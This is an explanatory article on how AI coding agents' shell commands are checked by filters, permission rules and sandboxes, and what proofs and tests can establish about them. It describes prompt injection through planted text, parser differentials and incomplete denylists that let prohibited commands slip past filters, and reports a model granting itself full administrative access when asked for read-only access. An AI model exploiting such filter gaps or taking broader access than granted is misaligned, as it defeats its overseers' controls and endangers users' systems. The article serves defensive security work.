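# Command filters and scoped permissions for AI agents: what proofs and tests can establish

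## How an AI agent's tool calls are checked before they run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so it acts through tools, which are functions the surrounding program offers it for tasks such as reading a file or searching the web. A tool call is a request to use one of these tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information, whether the request is to read a harmless file or make a payment.

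The most general tool is the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs (Bash is a common one on Linux). An agent with a shell can do nearly anything its user could do at the keyboard. Coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's own computer, depend on the shell, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that they run commands with the user's permissions. Developers therefore add software that decides which of the model's proposed calls may run. This software includes command filters, which read a proposed shell command and allow it, refuse it or ask a person, and permission systems, which refuse whatever nobody has granted.

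A tool call can be checked before it runs because code that the model does not control always runs between the model's request and the tool's execution. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop. The program sends the model a message and a list of tools, and the model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The program then runs the tool and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts.

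### Why the checks assume a hostile caller

Surapani and colleagues hold that an agent is not an inherently trusted decision-maker. The main reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) traces the weakness to the design of language models. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as a single stream of tokens, and nobody has a reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data. An agent asked only to summarize a bug report can therefore end up following an instruction written in the report.

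How often this works depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times and at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Newer models resist better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, compared with 19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. These rates are averages over a fixed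 set of attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying and may need only one success.

Models also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A check that stops this kind of call works the same way whether malice or error produced it, so designers commonly treat every call as if an attacker had written it.

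### One request, from proposal to effect

A developer may want an agent to inspect a project folder and answer questions without changing anything. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study that compares what the filters of eight coding agents approve with what the shell then does, provides a policy for this purpose. The policy allows 18 inspection programs, including `ls` (list files), `cat` (print a file) and `wc` (count lines and words). It also allows six read-only subcommands of the version-control program Git and restricted forms of two other utilities. It prohibits every lasting change to a file and every launch of a program outside the list. This kind of list is called an allowlist because it names what may run, whereas a denylist names what may not.

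A developer asks how long the README file is, and the model proposes the command `wc -l README.md`. So far the command is only text and has not run.

The agent program passes this text to the filter. A syntax-aware filter parses it into a program name, an option and a file name, while a cruder one matches it as a string. The syntax-aware filter approves the command because `wc` is on the list and nothing in the arguments writes to a file. A permission check then determines whether anyone has granted the agent access to that file. In Claude Code, the agent has access by default to the folder where the user started the program. When a call goes to a remote service, that service also checks the credential sent with the request. Coding agents often combine the filter and the permission check in one component.

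Next the program passes the command to the shell, which parses the text again and starts `wc`. Li found this step in all eight products. The shell may run inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files, network and processes a program can reach. For the read-only policy, the sandbox would block all writing. NVIDIA argues for this extra layer because a check inside the agent program can examine a call and its arguments but cannot monitor what happens once another process starts, while the operating system's limits cover every process however it started. The two layers are not always independent. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for the command rules in its coding agent Codex, states that an allow rule lets a matching command run outside the sandbox, so approving a command there also widens what it can reach.

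Finally, `wc` reads the file and prints a number, which the program returns to the model. If the command had printed the README itself, any instructions an attacker had planted there would have entered the model's input, and the model could then have proposed a tool call that the attacker chose.

### Allow, deny or ask

Most products give one of three verdicts on a tool call. Claude Code's rules allow, deny or ask, and Codex calls the same three verdicts allow, forbidden and prompt. Asking escalates the call, which means the program passes the decision to a person or another judge instead of approving the call automatically. That judge is increasingly a model. In August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, partly because users were approving 97% of prompts.

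Products differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex applies the strictest verdict among all matching rules, which has the same effect. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would run immediately under Docker's order but wait for confirmation under Claude Code's, so copying a policy from one product to another may change its meaning. Claude Code users can also add their own checks, called hooks, which run before the rules. A hook can deny a call, but if it returns "allow", Claude Code still evaluates the deny and ask rules.

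The program's default for calls that match no rule matters more. Under deny by default, the program refuses any call that no permission covers. The advantage is that forgetting a useful program on an allowlist only blocks the agent from running it, and somebody complains, whereas forgetting a dangerous program on a denylist lets the agent run it. NVIDIA recommends a tiered policy that ends in default-deny, but "deny" there means only that the user must approve each remaining call. Claude Code has a mode that is deny by default in the strict sense, because it never prompts and denies every call that would otherwise need approval.

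A checker fails closed if it refuses or escalates a tool call when it cannot parse its input or breaks down. Claude Code, for example, requires approval for commands it cannot fully parse and for all commands longer than 10,000 characters.

### Judging a description, limiting an authority

A filter predicts the effect of a tool call from its text, while a scope, a named bundle of permissions carried by a credential, limits what the agent can do with that credential. If an agent's mail credential has only the scope for reading, a mail service that enforces scopes will reject a request to send, however the model phrases it and even if a filter approved it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the effects it is authorized to produce. They add that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next,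 so permission to access a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. Surapani and colleagues note that a service may be able to identify exactly which agent sent a request but not determine whether that agent may take the requested action for a particular person.

Filters and scopes fail in different ways. If a filter wrongly allows a shell command, the command runs with all the rights of the user's account unless a sandbox restricts it. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to everything a program does, without the program choosing which right it is using. If a scope is too broad, the agent holds rights its task doesn't require, like the administrator role in the billing case, even if every check works as designed. Narrower grants help. The narrowest are capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name one resource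 and carry the right to use it in stated ways. But a scope that permits deletion permits both routine and disastrous deletions, and distinguishing them requires examining the individual call.

### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists dealt with callers who had legitimate access and possibly bad intentions long before language models existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs on it, so keeping outsiders away was no longer enough. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report on the problem, recommended a design based on a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for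 each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a program can alter gives no protection. The system must invoke it on every access. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. The monitor must also be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the period. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the check did not apply while most of the operating system was working on the program's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor failed the third requirement, because 200,000 to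 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely.

Command filters have trouble with all three requirements. Coding agents routinely edit files, and the files that hold their own rules may be in the same project folder. NVIDIA wants agents to be unable to change such files even when the user approves. A filter checks the command that starts a program but not the file accesses that follow, so Anthropic refers users to the sandbox if they need a limit on every process. A Bash filter is also hard to keep small, because it needs a parser for much of Bash's grammar and some knowledge of what each listed program does with its arguments. A sandbox comes closer to checking every access, but it relies on the core of an operating system, which is a lot of code. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but is not itself part of what has been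 proved. The trusted base of Anderson's proposal included reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine and working hardware.

### Soundness and its price

A checker is sound if it never approves an action that its policy prohibits, given its stated assumptions. In notation close to Li's, let δ(s) be the checker's verdict on a command s, and let Eff(s, σ) be the effects of running s when the files and settings of the computer are in state σ. The checker is sound for a policy Π if, for every s and every σ that satisfy the assumptions,

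δ(s) = allow implies that Π permits every effect in Eff(s, σ).

An approval that breaks this condition is a false allow. Li counts a false allow only if the command has an effect that the policy prohibits when run in a real shell without a sandbox. The count therefore excludes malformed commands that do nothing, but includes commands whose damage a sandbox would have contained.

The opposite error is a false refusal, in which the checker withholds approval from an action whose effects the policy permits. For example, the read-only policy permits the effects of a short loop that uses only a listed program to print the first line of every text file, but a filter that does not accept loops will refuse it or ask the developer about it. Answering may take the developer a few seconds. If nobody is there to answer, the agent may not finish the task.

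A checker is sound if it never approves an action that the policy prohibits. A checker that refuses everything is therefore sound for every policy, but an agent behind it cannot even count the lines in a file. Approving everything eliminates false refusals but makes every prohibited command a false allow. Because either error rate can be brought to zero by ignoring the other, a proof of soundness needs an accompanying measurement of how much permitted work the checker blocks.

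Li tested ShellPlan, a filter built to support proofs, with ten models. None of 90 attack runs succeeded against the filter, compared with 62 of 90 without it. The agents completed 74 of 100 harmless runs with ShellPlan and 93 without it. With the filter, six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 harmless runs, while four smaller models completed only 18 of 40. How much a sound filter reduces task completion evidently also depends on the model, probably because stronger models are better at rephrasing a command the filter will not accept. One production filter in the same study escalated only 4 of 161 read-only commands in a test collection, but it allowed 12 of 316 commands that were not read-only.

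These checks have drawbacks besides blocking work. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Escalation limits what the checker's soundness guarantee covers, since the guarantee applies to automatic approvals and not to a person's decisions. If the checker refers a deletion to a person who approves it, the checker remains sound because it approved nothing itself.

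### Policy, checker and execution

A claim that an agent's tool calls are safe combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The read-only policy restricts changing files and launching programs. Li treats reading files outside the project folder as out of scope, so an agent could obey the policy and still read a file of passwords. No proof about the checker would reveal this gap in the policy, because such a proof takes the policy as given.

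Whether the checker implements the policy is a definite question that proof and testing can address by comparing the checker's verdicts with the policy. Anderson already separated this question from the merits of the design. Certifying a system required a proof that its model was secure, then a separate demonstration that the working system corresponded to the model.

A monitor that intercepts each access as it happens leaves little room for a mismatch between the action checked and the action that runs. A command filter leaves more room, because it approves a string that the shell then interprets separately. Li describes the filter as checking one interpretation of the string while the shell executes another. When the two interpretations differ (a parser differential), the filter can correctly apply the right policy to a command other than the one that runs.

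## How command filters read shell commands

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, sets the order in which a shell processes a command (The Open Group, 2024). The shell first splits its input into words and operators and parses these into commands. In the next stage, called expansion, it replaces variables, wildcards and similar notations with their values. Finally, it connects the command to any files named for its input or output and starts the program. A syntax-aware filter repeats the splitting and parsing but usually stops before expansion, because the result depends on the variables and files that exist when the command runs.

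### From text to verdict

Suppose the developer who asked about the README also wants to see every line that contains a certain phrase. The model proposes a compound command:

`wc -l README.md && grep "install && run" README.md`

The `&&` after the first file name makes the shell run `grep`, a search program, only if `wc` succeeds. The `&&` inside the quotation marks is part of the phrase `grep` searches for.

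The filter starts by splitting the text into tokens. Quotation marks hold a word together, so this command consists of six words and one operator. The filter then builds a syntax tree, a data structure that records which tokens belong together. The operator `&&` sits at the top, with a branch for each of the two commands it joins. Each branch is a simple command, meaning a program name followed by its arguments. The filter walks through the tree and copies out the simple commands as lists of words:

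- `wc`, `-l`, `README.md`
- `grep`, `install && run`, `README.md`

Next the filter matches each list against the rules. In Codex, a rule is also a list of words, and it matches any command whose list begins with those words. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view` covers that command with any further arguments, but not a version with an option before `view`. GitHub's draft *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes the filter behind some of its Copilot agents. That filter's parser extracts only the program names, here `wc` and `grep`. To find a name, it strips any variable assignments from the front of a command and skips words such as `then` and `do`, which introduce a command but are not commands themselves.

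The last step combines the verdicts. If the rules give the verdict r(c) on a simple command c, and the string s contains the simple commands c₁ to cₙ, then

δ(s) = the strictest of r(c₁), …, r(cₙ),

where deny is stricter than ask and ask is stricter than allow. Claude Code approves a compound command only if every part is allowed, and the code editor VS Code follows the same principle, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The formula ignores the condition that `&&` expresses. The filter cannot know whether `wc` will succeed, so it assumes that `grep` may run.

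Li calls this kind of filter a parse-then-shell gate and describes it as having three components: a parser, a set of rules, and the sandbox settings under which the shell runs an approved string. The eight products in Li's study differ mostly in their parsers. Five use tree-sitter, a parsing library made for code editors, with a Bash grammar. One has a hand-written parser, and the other two use simpler tokenizers or text patterns. Because five products share a grammar, a mistake in it can affect several of them at once.

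### What text matching gets wrong

A cruder filter compares the whole command with a pattern as one string. If a rule allows anything beginning with `wc`, this filter would approve the README command without checking `grep`, and would approve any other command in its place after the `&&`. Splitting the string at every `&&` also fails, because it would produce three fragments, the last beginning with `run"`. The filter would then refuse a harmless search because no program by that name is on the list.

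Patterns that search the whole string have the opposite problem. A rule meant to stop the agent from installing software might match the word "install" anywhere in a command. It would then match the README search, where "install" is only the search term. A syntax tree distinguishes the two uses because a program name and an argument occupy different positions in it.

A detail as small as a space can also change which commands a pattern covers. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the allow rule `ls *` covers `ls` with any arguments, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain arguments fragile, because an agent can write the same request with its options in a different order or with a variable in place of an address.

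Many products therefore combine patterns with parsing. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes an editor that splits a chained command and tests each part against the user's patterns. This prevents a pattern for one command from approving another in the same chain, but the user still has to write patterns that match only the intended arguments.

A filter should match commands more strictly for allow rules than for deny rules, because an allow rule that matches too much approves commands it shouldn't, while a deny rule that matches too much only blocks some harmless work. Claude Code follows this principle when a command begins with variable assignments. A deny rule for a program applies regardless of which variables are set, but an allow rule applies only if those variables are on a built-in list of safe ones.

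### Failing closed on unfamiliar syntax

Bash has loops, conditions, functions, redirections and several ways of putting one command inside another. A programmer could write a filter that searches the tree for simple commands and ignores everything else, but then any structure the programmer had forgotten would pass unexamined. The safer design lists the structures that the filter understands and escalates the rest. For a small filter the whole definition can fit in three lines, where v(t) is the verdict on a tree t:

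- v(commands t₁ to tₙ joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or a pipe) = the strictest of v(t₁), …, v(tₙ)
- v(a simple command made only of plain words) = the verdict of the rules
- v(anything else) = ask

The last line makes the filter fail closed. If a new version of Bash or the parsing library introduces a structure, the filter escalates commands that use it until somebody has studied it and added a line for it. The same line has to cover faulty input. Tree-sitter was made for editors, where text is often half-typed, so it returns a tree even for a command with errors. It marks the parts it could not parse, and a filter has to check for those marks.

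Codex uses almost exactly this subset. It splits a script only if the script is a chain of plain words joined by the four operators above. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection, a loop or a substitution (a command whose output becomes part of another command), Codex treats it as a single call to Bash, so a rule for one of the programs inside cannot approve the whole script.

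The loop from the earlier example of a false refusal shows what this costs:

`for file in *.txt; do head -n 1 "$file"; done`

Codex does not split this command because it contains a loop, a wildcard and a variable. GitHub's parser splits it at the semicolons into three pieces. It finds the program name `head` in the second piece, but no program name in the first, which begins with `for`, or the third, which is `done`. A rule that allows `head` could therefore approve the whole loop. GitHub's parser accepts more ordinary commands this way, but its designers have to interpret more of the shell language correctly.

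If GitHub's parser finds no program name in a command, the filter denies the command unless a rule lists its exact text. GitHub also forbids developers from treating any parser output as proof that a command is safe. Claude Code treats a command that ends in `&&` as unparseable, even though the fault is small, and does not let an allow rule approve the part before the `&&`.

A filter also needs to parse each command with the grammar of the shell that will run it. VS Code uses the Bash grammar to parse commands for zsh and fish, two other shells, and Microsoft acknowledges that this can miss differences in syntax. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

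### Why no parser can read every script

Shell syntax is unusually hard to parse. In *Morbig*, Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018) describe a parser of the same name that reads shell scripts without running them. They needed it to verify the scripts that install and remove software on Debian, a version of Linux, because these scripts run with full administrative rights. The word `for` begins a loop in one position and is an ordinary argument in another, so a parser needs to know its place in the grammar to classify a word. A line break can have any of four meanings. In their talk *Parsing [S]hell*, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018) count some 5,000 lines of code in Bash's parser beyond the grammar itself.

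Enough work can overcome those difficulties. A deeper one comes from the way the shell alternates between reading and running. The Open Group requires a shell to execute each complete command before it splits the next one into tokens, which means that a command can change how the shell reads the following line. The `alias` command does so by defining a name that the shell will replace with other text before parsing. Régis-Gianas and Treinen built an example from this, which runs as follows with the names changed:

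```
if ./foo; then
    alias begin="for"
else
    alias begin=""
fi
begin name in Ada Bob; do echo $name; done
```

Whether these six lines are valid depends on the result of another program, `./foo`, which the shell runs first. If `./foo` reports success, `begin` stands for `for`, so the last line is an ordinary loop and the shell prints Ada and Bob. If `./foo` reports failure, `begin` stands for nothing. The last line then starts with `name`, which the shell reads as a program name, and the shell reports a syntax error because the `do` that follows is not part of a loop.

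No parser can always predict how the shell will read the last line. Suppose `./foo` runs an arbitrary program P and then reports success. The shell will read the last line as a loop if P finishes, and will never reach it if P runs forever. A parser that could always predict this could also tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017) conclude in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* that even splitting an unrestricted shell script into classified tokens is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm does it correctly for every script.

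They also show that a small restriction restores decidability. If `alias` occurs only at the top level of a script, outside every condition and loop, a parser can keep track of the definitions itself. Morbig accepts aliases only there. In 2017 it parsed 99.9% of the 31,521 shell scripts in Debian's collection, and a year later Régis-Gianas and Treinen reported that it processed all of them in about nine seconds. But a parser can accept a script and still misread it, and the two researchers answered their own question of whether they trusted Morbig with a firm no.

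In practice, aliases are a small problem for a filter, because it can escalate any command that contains `alias`, and an agent seldom needs one. The filter can do the same with `eval`, which assembles a command from pieces of text while the script is running. The success on Debian's scripts is only limited reassurance, because Debian's package maintainers, unlike an attacker who controls the model's proposals, have no reason to write scripts that confuse a parser.

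### Words that change before the program starts

Even if the syntax tree is correct, the program may receive different words from those in the tree, because the shell expands them first. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, divide this expansion into four stages. The shell first inserts home directories, variable values, the output of substituted commands and the results of arithmetic. It then splits some of the results into separate words, replaces wildcards with matching file names and removes quotation marks.

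If the variable `x` holds the text `a b`, for instance, `ls $x` looks up two files called `a` and `b`, while `ls "$x"` looks up one file called `a b`. A filter that doesn't know the value of `x` cannot determine which files the command concerns. The filter reads the words w, but the program receives expand(w, σ), where σ is again the state of the computer's files and settings. A sound filter must be correct for every σ that its assumptions permit.

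A filter can handle shell expansion by refusing it altogether, as Codex does when it limits splitting to plain words, or by allowing a command only if every possible expansion is safe. Claude Code runs `wc -l src/*.py` without asking for permission, whichever files match, because no option of `wc` changes anything and so no file name could make the command harmful. It does ask for permission when `sort` or `find` is used with an unquoted wildcard, because these programs have options that write files or start other programs, and the wildcard might expand into one of those options. This approach allows more commands than a ban on wildcards would, but it depends on a correct description of every option of `wc`.

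A proof about expansion needs an exact account of what the shell does, and the POSIX standard is not exact enough. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places relevant to the shell where the standard leaves behaviour "unspecified" and 17 where it leaves it "undefined". So they wrote Smoosh, a formal semantics that gives mathematical rules for how each step of a shell computation follows from the one before. The rules cover expansion and evaluation, including variables, redirections, functions and the starting of programs. Smoosh is also a working shell, so Greenberg and Blatt could test the rules by running them. They compared it with seven other shells on three test suites and found that it followed the standard most closely.

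Smoosh's rules start from a finished syntax tree, which the program gets from the parser of an existing shell called dash. One of the three test suites found a single bug in Smoosh, and it came from that parser. A filter's designers could use Smoosh to prove what follows from a given tree, but they would have to show separately that their own parser produces the same tree as the shell. They would also have to account for differences between Bash, which adds its own features, and the POSIX shell that Smoosh models. Smoosh defines how a shell starts a program such as `wc` but doesn't define what the program then does.

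### What an allowed program will do

A rule that allows `wc` relies on someone having read its manual or code and concluded that it only counts. For many useful programs, reading the manual or code is not enough, because they run other code. For example, Li's test policy for ordinary development work allows `npm test`, which runs whatever tests a JavaScript project contains. To predict the command's effects, a filter would have to analyze those tests.

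Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits such analysis. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Whether a program ever deletes a file is such a property, and the argument resembles the one about aliases. For any program P that only calculates, we can write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file exactly if P finishes, so an algorithm that could always predict deletion would solve Turing's problem.

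It would be a mistake to infer that no filter can be sound. The theorems rule out a filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe" correctly for every command. Soundness only requires that the filter never approve a prohibited action, and the filter may escalate whatever it cannot settle. Let S be the set of all commands whose effects the policy permits in every relevant state of the computer. S is undecidable for a policy such as "delete nothing". But the designers can choose a smaller set A inside S for which membership is easy to check, such as chains of plain words that begin with well-understood programs and use only well-understood options. The filter then follows the rule

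δ(s) = allow if s is in A, and ask otherwise.

The filter is sound exactly when every command in A belongs to S. Any proof of soundness has to rely on a description of each program in A.

The theorems imply that a sound filter must escalate infinitely many harmless commands. If it escalated only finitely many, adding them to A would make A equal S, and S would be decidable, which it is not. There is also no best sound filter, because adding a harmless command that A leaves out always gives a larger one. A developer's main concern is whether an agent would actually propose the harmless commands outside A.

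A sound filter also needs a guarantee that the shell reads each command in A as the filter does. One way to get this guarantee is to start the programs directly from the parsed lists, without the shell.

### Listing what may run and what may not

The set A is a finite allowlist, so its designers can check what each entry, such as `wc` or `grep`, does. The entries have to describe arguments as well as names, because some arguments make an inspection program write files or launch other programs. Li found that all eight products approved some commands of this kind.

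A denylist puts a much larger burden on its authors than an allowlist does. A denylist can enforce a policy against deleting files only if it contains every command that can delete a file, whether deletion is the command's main purpose, a minor option or something a script could make it do. Its authors must therefore know what all the programs they leave off the list can do. Installing a new program can also make a denylist incomplete, while an allowlist remains as sound as it was.

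*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 denylists from real projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not fully block the operations they targeted. This is roughly the expected result, since a complete denylist would have to list every command that performs an operation, and that list has no natural end. Anthropic similarly describes its own deny rules as covering the form of a command that Claude usually produces, not as a security boundary around the program.

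Deny rules are still useful against mistakes. A model that deletes a folder by mistake will generally use the obvious command. Zed, for example, has a few built-in rules that block the recursive deletion of critical folders such as the user's home directory, and no setting can turn them off. Deny rules can also narrow a broad allow rule, because most products give deny rules priority. Both uses reduce the number of bad outcomes, but neither shows that the prohibited effect cannot occur.

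### Scoring a command's risk

Some filters estimate how dangerous each command looks instead of sorting commands into a proven set and a remainder. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, *CARE*, which works in three stages.

It begins by rewriting the command in a standard form, so that superficial differences in quoting or wrapping matter less. In the second stage it parses the result and computes four scores between 0 and 1. They measure the risk suggested by the program and its options, by the files it touches, by resemblance to 139 known patterns of harmful commands, and by the structure of the syntax tree. CARE adds them up with fixed weights:

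risk = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command with a total below 0.15, denies one at 0.35 or above, and marks anything in between with a warning. A command that scores 0.60 for its program and zero on everything else has a total of 0.18 and gets a warning. In the third stage, which resolves the warnings, CARE denies a command at once if there is strong evidence of danger, such as an attempt to write to a protected path. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model, with instructions to deny it if the evidence is unclear. Only 23 of the 549 commands in the main test went to the model, so the average decision took 2.32 milliseconds.

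Of those 549 commands, 220 were dangerous and 329 were safe. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous ones (75.91%) and 3 of the safe ones, a false-positive rate of 0.91%. Liu and colleagues summarize this as an F1 score of 85.64%. F1 combines the share of dangerous commands that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are justified:

F1 = 2 × 167 / (2 × 167 + 3 + 53) = 334 / 390 ≈ 85.64%

The 53 in the denominator is the number of dangerous commands that CARE approved, nearly one in four. A filter can approve many dangerous commands and still have a high F1 score, because F1 also rises when there are few false alarms. Still, CARE did better than the alternatives in the same test. A language model that judged every command reached 73.09%, with a false-positive rate of 11.25%.

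The figure also depends on the commands in the test. On three other collections, CARE's F1 score ranged from 66.33% to 88.62%, and its false-positive rate rose to between 8% and 13%. Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 600 commands in response to requests for attacks. Without a filter, 74.83% of them ran successfully in a test environment. CARE reduced this to 52.50%, and a version of CARE that never consulted a language model reduced it to 37.33%. The model CARE consulted had approved some commands that the fixed rules would have stopped, perhaps because the same model had written them.

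The designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the version without a language model, lowering the warning threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 75.91% to 96.82%, but the filter then also blocked 23.10% of the safe ones. Every setting they tried let some dangerous commands through.

Soundness is a claim about every possible command, whereas an F1 score measures performance on a particular sample. Liu and colleagues calculate that if one command in a hundred were dangerous, and the dangerous commands resembled those in the main test, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous commands in every 10,000 commands and miss about 24. But an attacker who finds a command that CARE misses can use it every time. Liu and colleagues therefore present CARE as partial risk reduction and recommend using a sandbox alongside it.

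A scoring filter can assess commands that contain loops, variables or unfamiliar programs, which a sound filter has to escalate. A product could use a small proven allowlist to approve routine commands and a scoring filter, in place of a tired developer, to assess the rest. The proof would then cover the allowlist's approvals, and the measured error rate would apply to the scoring filter's decisions.

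## Proving that the approved command is the one that runs

A command filter approves a string based on how the filter parses it, but what runs depends on how the shell parses it. In November 2026, Li published a formal definition of this setup, a filter that avoids it, and two theorems about that filter.

The definition treats the parser, rules and sandbox settings of a parse-then-shell gate G as functions:

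G = (parse, rules, κ)

Here parse(s) is the list of simple commands that the parser finds in a string s, and the verdict is

δ(s) = rules(parse(s)).

If the verdict is "allow", the gate sends the original string s to a system shell under the settings κ(s). The rules judge parse(s), but the shell splits s into its own list, cmds(s). A proof that the rules judge every list correctly would therefore establish what runs only if parse(s) = cmds(s) for every string the gate approves.

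It is hard to prove that the command a filter approves is the one the shell runs. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that the joint security of programs that exchange messages depends on their parsing those messages equivalently. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars describe the same language if both belong to the simplest classes, the regular and the deterministic context-free languages. For richer classes the question is undecidable, and the shell language is far richer. This does not rule out a proof about one particular pair of parsers, but the proof would have to cover all of Bash's large parser, and somebody would have to redo it whenever either parser changed.

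Sassaman and colleagues recommend shrinking the language instead. To protect a database, for example, a developer can define the small part of the query language SQL that an application needs and generate a parser for only that part. Li's filter, ShellPlan, does this for Bash and also removes the second parser.

Matching parsers would still leave two gaps in the definition. A utility (a small standard program such as `wc`) can write a file because of an argument that both parsers read correctly. Also, since κ depends on s, an approval can loosen the sandbox, as it does in Codex. Li therefore requires a system to run the same representation that the policy checked, permit only listed forms of each utility's arguments, and never let an approval change the sandbox. An early prototype of ShellPlan, which had no descriptions of the utilities, allowed 32 of 55 test commands that did harm purely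 through their arguments.

### Compiling the command once

ShellPlan first compiles the string into a data structure called a plan. If it meets syntax outside its subset of Bash, it escalates and gives a reason. A plan is either a simple command or two plans joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` or a pipe. A simple command has the form

c = ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩,

where A holds any variable assignments in front of the command, w₀ is the program name, the other words are its arguments, and R lists its redirections in order. The program name must be fixed text, so no variable can supply it. The arguments may contain variables, wildcards and substitutions, and ShellPlan compiles each substitution into a smaller plan nested inside the word. This covers more of Bash than the plain words that Codex splits, but it has no loops, conditions or functions.

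The compound command about the README becomes a plan with two simple commands, neither of which has assignments or redirections:

⟨–, [`wc`] [`-l`] [`README.md`], –⟩ && ⟨–, [`grep`] [`install && run`] [`README.md`], –⟩

Next, ShellPlan checks the plan against the policy Π. Li writes Π ⊢ P ok when the policy authorizes plan P, which requires every simple command in the plan, including those inside substitutions, to meet these conditions:

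- The policy permits the program, and the program is not an interpreter such as Python or a tool for launching other programs.
- If ShellPlan has a specification for the program, the arguments fit it.
- The assignments set only variables on a short list, which covers language, time zone and display.
- The redirections stay within limits described below.
- No command that runs alongside Git in a pipeline writes a file by redirection or lacks a specification.

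If one simple command fails, ShellPlan escalates the whole string before any of it has run.

Once the plan passes, ShellPlan executes it without a shell. It handles the `&&` itself, running `grep` only if `wc` succeeds. It starts each program with `execve`, the Linux system call that loads a program and passes it a list of arguments. Because `execve` takes a list, nothing has to split a string again, and `install && run` reaches `grep` as one argument.

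Before starting each program, ShellPlan expands the variables and wildcards in that program's arguments, checks the result again, and stops if it no longer fits the specification. Because ShellPlan performs the expansion itself, it only has to check the words that expansion produced, whereas an ordinary filter must be right about every possible expansion. Stopping at this point can leave a job half finished, because earlier commands in the plan may already have run.

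### Specifying each utility

The specification of a program b is a set Σ_b of acceptable argument lists. It defines which options the program may receive, which of those take a value, and how many file names may follow. ShellPlan escalates everything else. For example, the specification for `sort` omits the options that write a file or start another program. The specifications cover 20 utilities, including Git, which is limited to six read-only subcommands.

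Arguments are still parsed twice, once by ShellPlan and once by the program itself. For example, `wc -lw` means the same as `wc -l -w`, and ShellPlan has to split the combined form exactly as `wc` does. Option syntax is much simpler than shell syntax, so Li could test it broadly. ShellPlan and the installed programs agreed, for all 1,213 options tested, on whether the option takes the next word as its value. There had been nine disagreements in an earlier round.

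A list of options is not enough for some programs, such as the text editor `sed`, which takes a script that can write files or run commands. ShellPlan has `sed` check the script in its own restricted mode, which rejects such scripts, and keeps that mode on when it runs the program.

Git is harder to specify because its behaviour also depends on settings stored in the project. Some of these settings cause Git to run arbitrary commands, as GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains. According to Git's *docs*, cloning a repository does not copy its settings, so inspecting a fresh clone is generally safe, but running Git inside a repository directory from an untrusted source is not. Li assumes the worse case, in which the attacker controls everything in the workspace, including Git's own files.

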